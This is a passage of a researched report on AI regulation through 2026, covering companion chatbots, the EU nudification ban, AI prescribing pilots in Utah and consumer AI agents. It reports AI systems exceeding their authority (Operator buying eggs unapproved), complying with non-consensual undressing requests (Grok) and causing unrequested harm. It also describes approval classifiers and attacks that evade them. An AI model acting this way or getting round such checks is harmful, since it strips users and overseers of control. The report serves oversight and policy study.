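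California's governor signed SB 243 a month later, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, saying that it might amount to a total ban.

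The companies had already adopted much of what SB 243 requires. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session, which is stricter than the law's reminder every three hours. In November 2025, before the law took effect, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. Psychiatric Times (2025) attributed the pressure on OpenAI and its competitors to lawsuits and media criticism. Both firms acted while defending lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which supports that view.

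An age limit works only if the company can tell who is a child. The Garante had demanded age checks from OpenAI in April 2023, more than two years before the Raine family sued. No one can know whether better checks in the United States would have prevented either death. But the demand shows at least one regulator had identified the risk to children early, so ignorance does not fully explain why American rules came so late.

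Legal tools explain more of it. The Garante could act because a company lacked a lawful basis for using data, without proving that anyone had been hurt. American regulators had no comparable general privacy law. The harm was also hidden because only the user and the company could see the conversations. The Raines learned what their son had discussed with ChatGPT by reading his phone after he died. By contrast, a blocked street in San Francisco led to emergency calls that the city could count.

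Under SB 243, a company may still design a chatbot to form a lasting attachment with an adult, or with a child if it gives the required warnings. The company does not have to prove beforehand that such relationships are safe, or bring a person into the conversation when the user seems to be in danger.

Attachment also makes a chatbot harder to withdraw. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. This was the kind of easy correction that Collingridge recommended. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, users protested that they had lost something like a friend. The company restored it for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A regulator removing a popular companion would face similar protests and have less control over the replacement than OpenAI had.

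### Nudification apps, a use that Europe reversed

Apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes had existed since at least 2019. The developer of DeepNude, an early example, withdrew it within days of press attention, but others copied the idea. The practice became far more visible around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs and it often complied.

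The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban such images. The European Parliament and the member states added a ban while negotiating the postponed deadlines, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

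The ban covers AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. The second part matters more for chatbots. It allows a general image generator to stay on the market but makes its developer responsible for preventing it from producing such material.

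Widespread use did not protect nudification as it had protected Uber. The people it harmed were easy to identify and sympathise with, while those who enjoyed it were unlikely to lobby for it openly. Developers also lost little by removing the feature, because the rest of their products stayed intact. Ending naked access in share trading had been feasible for much the same reason. Companion chatbots are harder to restrict, because the attachment that can harm some users is also what many customers pay for.

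The ban took effect only four days ago, so there is no record of enforcement yet. Regulators can press a company that runs its own service, such as X, to block these requests. They will have a harder time with image models that people have already downloaded, because no company can withdraw or update those copies.

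## Medical AI that acts without a doctor, 2018 to December 2026

An American company that wants to sell software for diagnosing a disease normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT without asking any regulator. The company has to produce evidence before it has customers, so it cannot ask its users to lobby for it the way Uber did. State law adds a second barrier by allowing only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs.

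Requiring permission before launch leaves gaps. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on what the maker intends it for, so a general chatbot can discuss a patient's symptoms without the clearance a diagnostic product would need. Permission also depends on pre-launch tests, which may not show how a product performs after years in ordinary clinics.

### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients may lose their sight if the damage isn't found in time. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx, an Iowa company, built IDx-DR to check for this damage in a family doctor's office. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year. No clinician has to look at the photographs. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous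 diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the main evidence for that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. Specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a retinal scan of the same patients, and graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these to decide who had the disease. IDx froze its software before the trial began, so the company could not adjust it to fit the results.

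The researchers could compare the software with the graders for 819 people. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others (its specificity). The targets, set beforehand in discussion with the FDA, were 85 and 82.5 per cent. Sensitivity was close to its target. Its margin of error, 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, extended below 85, and the figure would have been 80.7 per cent if the software had been wrong about all 40 participants whom the reading centre could not grade. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, but the fixed targets and outside graders left the company little room to bias the results in its favour.

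An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the tougher standard of comparison, the less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. If the FDA had accepted laboratory results, doctors would have overestimated the system's accuracy when they started using it.

The trial tested the software for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Still, an eye doctor might have noticed the sign, and a patient whom the software tells to come back in a year could easily assume that the whole eye is healthy.

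### How one device opened a class

The FDA automatically places a new kind of device in its highest risk class, where each maker must go through a full approval. IDx instead used *De Novo* classification, in which the FDA moves a novel device of low or moderate risk into a lower class and sets conditions for it. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the FDA's decision created a new classification for devices of the same type, with IDx-DR as the *predicate* to which later makers can compare their own devices.

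A later maker can then apply for clearance by showing *substantial equivalence*. Its device must have the same intended use as the predicate, be as safe and effective, and have no technical differences that raise new kinds of safety question. The FDA's decision about one company's product thus set a formal precedent that gave its competitors an easier legal route.

EyeArt, a rival system, received clearance in 2020 based on its own trial, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that the maker of another system, AEYE-DS, ran with more than 1,200 patients in total. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, has also adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two. The picture has less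 contrast and covers less of the retina. The company funded a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, and the FDA advised on its design, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

Critics of substantial equivalence worry that because each device has to resemble only an earlier one, small differences can add up until the newest product has little in common with the one originally tested. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of a recalled metal hip implant through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, had recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the process, because similarity to an older device does not establish that either one is safe. The FDA, which had commissioned the report, answered that it should improve the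 process rather than replace it. In 2018 the agency proposed steering makers towards more recent predicates.

The eye-screening systems have largely avoided this problem so far. The FDA's conditions for the class require clinical data on each device's accuracy, so a maker cannot rely on IDx's trial alone. A hip implant that reached patients with no clinical trial of its own is therefore a poor guide to this class. Later makers inherited mostly the form of the test. Standards could still slip if the FDA began to accept weaker comparisons or lower targets.

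IDx also set an example on liability that others have been slower to follow. It takes contractual responsibility for the system's performance in place of the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its product.

### Utah suspends a rule

Utah's state code makes it unlawful to issue a prescription without licensed authority (Utah Legislature). In 2024, the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can negotiate temporary exceptions to state rules for AI companies. The office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant an exception, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

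In October 2025 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the rule against Doctronic for these renewals, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, runs for 12 months with one possible extension. Patients keep their right to sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

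A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Its list of about 190 drugs includes vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. The software may not start a new treatment or change a dose. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

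Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. Utah has since made similar agreements with Legion Health for some psychiatric medicines and with Nolla Health for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Issue new prescriptions and refills for acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
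| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Then | 5 to 10 per cent each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98 per cent, then over 99 | No figure announced |

The numbers come from Doctronic's own proposal, which the state attached to the agreement. The proposal does not explain why 250 patients are enough for the software to start acting alone. Dinsmore describes a stricter version, with 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug. That would make more sense, because the list includes both vitamins and blood thinners.

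Legion's agreement uses the same numbers as Doctronic's, 250 and 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, so Doctronic's guess seems to have become Utah's starting point within months. The state improved on it by adding pass marks to Legion's agreement. Under the earlier agreement, Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with its software, and officials then decide whether the result is good enough.

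### What the first reviews found

About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In most of the disagreements, a second doctor thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raised the figure to 97 per cent. That measure is generous, because a second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. Doctors thought the software had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew and passed to them.

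The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Neither figure would meet the standard set for Legion. However, a doctor who asks for more information has not found a dangerous error. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most measures of benefit for later stages. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit.

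Doctors may also review fewer cases in the next stage than Utah's agreement requires. The agreement calls for a doctor to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10 per cent of cases. The office's director can amend the proposal in writing without negotiating a new agreement.

### The medical board objects

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although Doctronic had presented the pilot in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share results with it. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

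The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. This was a fair answer about the first stage, but the purpose of the pilot was for the software to later issue renewals before any doctor had seen them, and the response did not address whether it should.

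The objections led officials to propose tighter terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, cited public criticism by members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring safety questions and regular doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement from its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office had screened the drug list before launch and still left flecainide on it, so the board might have caught the problem earlier if it had been consulted.

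The office was less receptive to a demand that the software have access to each patient's full medical record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test or a new diagnosis. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, but required neither. A strict requirement would have excluded many people with no regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at about 22 per cent of Utah adults. The office also argued that pharmacists and online doctors already renew prescriptions with little information, so the requirement would hold AI to a higher standard than people.

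That last argument judges care by existing custom, a standard Learned Hand rejected in the tugboat case, and the office concedes in its memorandum that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor can at least talk to the patient face to face. Drug Topics (2026) carried a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, but Doctronic's software cannot. The office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

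### New prescriptions, and the federal question

Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes a step further by letting AI start treatment. Adults in Utah send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses among treatments that clinicians have approved in advance. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations in real cases, and that the company worked with the medical board before launch.

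An unsuitable acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so Nolla's shorter first stage is defensible. But Utah moved from renewals to new prescriptions nine months after its first pilot opened, and for at least seven of those months Doctronic's doctors were still checking every case in advance. The renewal pilot therefore could not have given the state much experience of software prescribing on its own. It had, however, supplied a legal form and a three-stage plan for the next company to adapt.

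Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that Nolla remains subject to federal law and that the exception is not an endorsement. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law allows only licensed humans to prescribe. The FDA appears not to have answered publicly. If it stays silent while more pilots open, companies may start to treat a state's permission as sufficient.

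Other states have the legal means to follow Utah. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes for temporary exceptions, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. None of these steps allows an AI to prescribe in another state, and the dispute with Utah's medical board may lead some states to consult their own boards first.

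### One firm's trial and one state's waiver

IDx had to show that its software was accurate before selling it to clinics. Doctronic offered weaker evidence when it applied for permission. Its main study compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations, which is a different task from renewing long-term medicines. To support its application, the company also cited more than 14 million conversations on its free health chatbot, which it had run since 2023 without needing permission.

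The two routes also measure success differently. The IDx trial compared the software's results with the best available evidence of who had the disease, whereas Utah measures how often doctors agree with the AI. Agreement is a weaker test, because doctors can be wrong too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, judged by the same standard as the trial, detected only 33 to 73 per cent of cases. Software that missed the same patients would have agreed closely with those doctors. Doctronic's reviewers also judge each renewal from information the AI gathered, so if it fails to ask about a symptom, they may have no way to notice.

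Utah's approach is much easier to reverse than the FDA's. The state can end a pilot at once, while few patients depend on it, and each agreement covers only one company for a limited time. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. An FDA classification stays in force until the agency changes it and is open to every maker that qualifies, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence first. But in Utah, patients are already returning to Doctronic for second and third prescriptions, and its founders hope to add diabetes and weight-loss injections. By the time the legislature considers a permanent rule, it may face users who would miss the service. It will have evidence about their health only if the office collects the measures of benefit that it postponed.

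## AI agents that act for their users, 2024 to December 2026

Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah before its software could renew a prescription. Companies that sell general-purpose AI agents needed no comparable agreement before letting the agents send email or spend money, and they have mostly decided for themselves when an agent must stop and ask the user.

An AI agent needs access to whatever a person would use for the same task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a television its owner bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The agent probably has to read the owner's email to find the receipt. It also needs a browser to look up the policy and a login to the owner's account at the shop. If it had bought the television itself,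 it would also have needed a way to pay.

The agent's maker, the user and the shop all control this access. The maker sets the defaults, such as which actions always require approval. The user connects accounts and approves or refuses what the agent proposes. The shop can let the agent in or block it. None of the three is a regulator, though all must follow existing law on contracts, payments and computer misuse.

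A password usually gives an agent access to a whole account, even if the user wants to permit only some actions. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had noticed the same problem with human assistants. In a comment reprinted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, she remarked on "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions". An inbox also holds other people's messages. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer, who may never have agreed to let an agent read it.

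### How the defaults changed

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its Claude models look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. It was for developers, who built products on it and chose when those products required approval. Anthropic advised them to run it on an isolated virtual machine, keep passwords away from it, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences.

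OpenAI brought the same method to consumers in January 2025 with Operator, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. Futurism reported that, under the launch rules, Operator was supposed to ask before "any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email". It also refused bank transfers. In February, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the approval of its user, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, according to a later AARP account. The rule relied on the model's training, so a single lapse was enough to break it.

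ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator in July 2025 and followed much the same rules. An OpenAI spokesperson said the agent would ask before making purchases and refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. Users also had to keep watching while it worked on certain sites.

Coding agents, which write and run programs on the user's computer, have moved furthest from this model. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked before each action by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks any that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user.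 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking before each action. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse works on its own computer in the cloud and is free for most uses (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This plan gives Meta a financial reason to make buying through the agent easy.

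Three weeks after Muse launched, OpenAI released a rival called Dots. A Dot also has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, but it can then only read from the owner's apps. An automatic check must clear any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

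In November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for purchases. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the card network issues a token, a stand-in for the card number, only after this approval, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. The approval step is much harder to bypass than Operator's rule, because without it the agent has no token to pay with.

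On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots, which had required a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The company told reporters that work with early users had made Dots more reliable and that more efficient models had made the expansion affordable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can also now sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). This could reopen the gap that Wallet had closed, because an agent that can log in to a shop with the owner's card on file may be able to order without a token. The automatic check would then have to catch the purchase.

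| Product | What needed a person's approval at launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Whatever the developer chose | Still largely the developer's choice |
| Operator, January 2025 | Orders, emails and other significant actions; bank transfers refused | Withdrawn, as is its successor, ChatGPT agent |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Each action, unless the user changed the settings | An automatic check decides by default on individual and team plans |
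| ChatGPT changing files and calendars in connected apps, March 2026 | Off until a workplace administrator enabled each app | Low-risk actions run automatically unless another setting applies |
| Dots, September 2026 | Automatic check for actions affecting accounts; every Wallet purchase from November | The same, with stored passwords now available |

The row on connected apps draws on AI Central's *Chatbot No Longer* for the cautious launch in March and on OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* for the looser default in place by late August. OpenAI lists purchases, deletions and sending messages among the actions that may need extra review.

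OpenAI's desktop app still asks users for approval by default, and they must enable automatic review or full access in the settings before they can select either, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the same three choices for OpenAI's coding agent inside Microsoft's editor. This set of choices is becoming an industry custom.

OpenAI does not intend to keep requiring users to approve every purchase. It said it expected users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", with limits set in advance on spending, categories of goods or time periods (quoted in Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

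### What users do with the power to approve

The best public data on how users approve agents' actions come from Anthropic and mostly concern programmers. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents built on Claude. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users who had completed around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time.

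Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used the tool about ten times. A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and its next stop. Anthropic attributes the difference to people no longer checking each step and instead watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong, which would be a sensible change if they do watch.

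The longest periods of unattended work grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that it came partly from users growing more trusting or taking on more ambitious work, as well as from better software.

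Experience may explain less of the increase in automatic approval than it appears to. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase came from people finding a setting they already wanted, as Anthropic acknowledged. People who dislike the tool are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic's figures from the summer cast doubt on how effective manual approval had been. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. By June, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

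Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

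The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. Requiring a person's approval in addition to the automatic check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, while causing continual interruptions.

Real users may do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work,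 and because an AI model graded the harm.

Still, the decline over a session fits what happened to air-defence crews and to the operator of Uber's car in Tempe. People may be better at reviewing a few larger decisions. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Many of those rejections were probably about taste, not danger, but they show that people had read the plan.

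The automatic check also fails sometimes. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past it, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

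Company logs leave out much of what a regulator would want to know. They record that a user clicked "approve" but not whether the user had read the request, and they seldom show what happened afterwards, such as whether an email misled its recipient. Anthropic could see individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, but could not reliably connect them into whole tasks. The figures also describe one company's customers, many of them programmers who can often undo a mistake by restoring a saved copy, which someone whose agent books the wrong flight cannot do.

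### Contracts that programs make

American law allowed software to form contracts long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew the terms.

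The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. They were mainly thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed instructions. But in their official commentary they anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the law accordingly. A court would therefore probably treat a purchase by a Dot as its owner's purchase.

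This rule gives sellers certainty but does little for a user whose agent makes a mistake. Under the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The Act provides no similar remedy for a person whose own agent orders ten televisions instead of one. Wallet preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but the extra televisions are not defective if they work. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, which helps a user whose agent exceeded that authority but can be used against a user who approved without reading.

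*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that acted for the seller rather than the buyer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

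The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page supplies it, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. As a small-claims decision, the ruling binds no other court, but lawyers advising companies on chatbots cite it widely. A similar California statute, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

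Together, these rules hold businesses and users responsible for their own programs. They leave open how much an agent's maker owes a user whose agent fails. Robinhood tries to settle that question in its own favour by describing customers' trading agents as third-party tools.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user can give an agent a password for a site whose owner does not want agents there. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon also had a commercial reason to object, because it sells advertising that an agent may ignore.

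An older case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' permission was not enough for a company to keep logging in to Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. In Amazon's case, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept Comet's agent off the site while the lawsuit continued.

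The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026, finding Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its servers in violation of the hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

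The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). This reasoning favours early deployers, but the court protected Comet because it was new, not because it was already established.

Other makers can now cite the ruling, but it concerns only a preliminary order and one statute, so Amazon can continue its lawsuit. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas Muse and Dots run on computers in the cloud. A court might be less willing to find that the user alone is accessing the site when the visit comes from a machine the agent's maker provides.

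The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to admit anyone. Steele reports that Amazon blocked Muse almost immediately. United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict agents both on its own site and through travel agencies, and Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. A large website can block any agent it can recognise without outside help, whereas taxi owners had to ask a regulator to stop Uber.

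### What standards bodies and payment networks have written

Card networks have a strong interest in making agents recognisable. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced systems that issue payment tokens for a particular agent to use. Visa followed that October with a protocol that lets an agent prove its identity to a shop, so that the shop does not treat it as a malicious bot. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, users digitally sign for the exact basket and price if they are present for the purchase, or sign instructions in advance, such as a maximum price, if they are not.

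These designs draw more on earlier payment technology than on AI agents; phone wallets, for example, had used tokens in place of card numbers since 2014. But the second kind of purchase in Google's protocol closely resembles the advance approval OpenAI now plans, so the industry had described a way for agents to buy unsupervised more than a year before OpenAI offered users any version of it. If card networks adopt the same method, they may set the limits of shopping agents' autonomy before any legislature does, because shops that take cards must follow the networks' rules.

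American government work on agents has concentrated on security and identity. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary technical standards, published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. NIST proposed considering existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a person give one app limited access to another without sharing a password, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models to other software. A company's early design could well become part of an official standard. Standards bodies usually start with what people already use, so this would not be surprising or necessarily bad, but Anthropic designed its protocol to connect tools, not to settle how much an agent should be allowed to do.

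Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, addresses approval more directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access from the start and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions or payments. Operator had followed a similar rule a year earlier, but the similarity is weak evidence of copying, because any careful drafter would probably choose payments and deletions. The framework also warns that reviewers may come to trust the system too much, a problem that Anthropic's experiment later measured.

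The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and an ordinary shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk. Older European payment law matters more. Since 2019, it has generally required customers paying online to confirm their identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, with the confirmation linked to a specific amount and recipient. There are exceptions, including for small and recurring payments. Having the user approve each purchase, as Wallet does, resembles this rule. The advance approval OpenAI plans would be harder to reconcile with it, since the user may give permission before the shop or price is settled. Europe could therefore keep a person's approval because of a law meant to prevent card fraud.

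### Which permissions are hard to withdraw

Automatic approval in coding is the hardest precedent to reverse. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 people who used Claude Code were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. By then, some companies had reorganised their work around agents that run unattended. The self-driving car company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. A rule requiring a person to approve each command would end this unattended work, and on the evidence so far it would catch few dangerous commands. Users would also evade it, as many did when approval was still the default.

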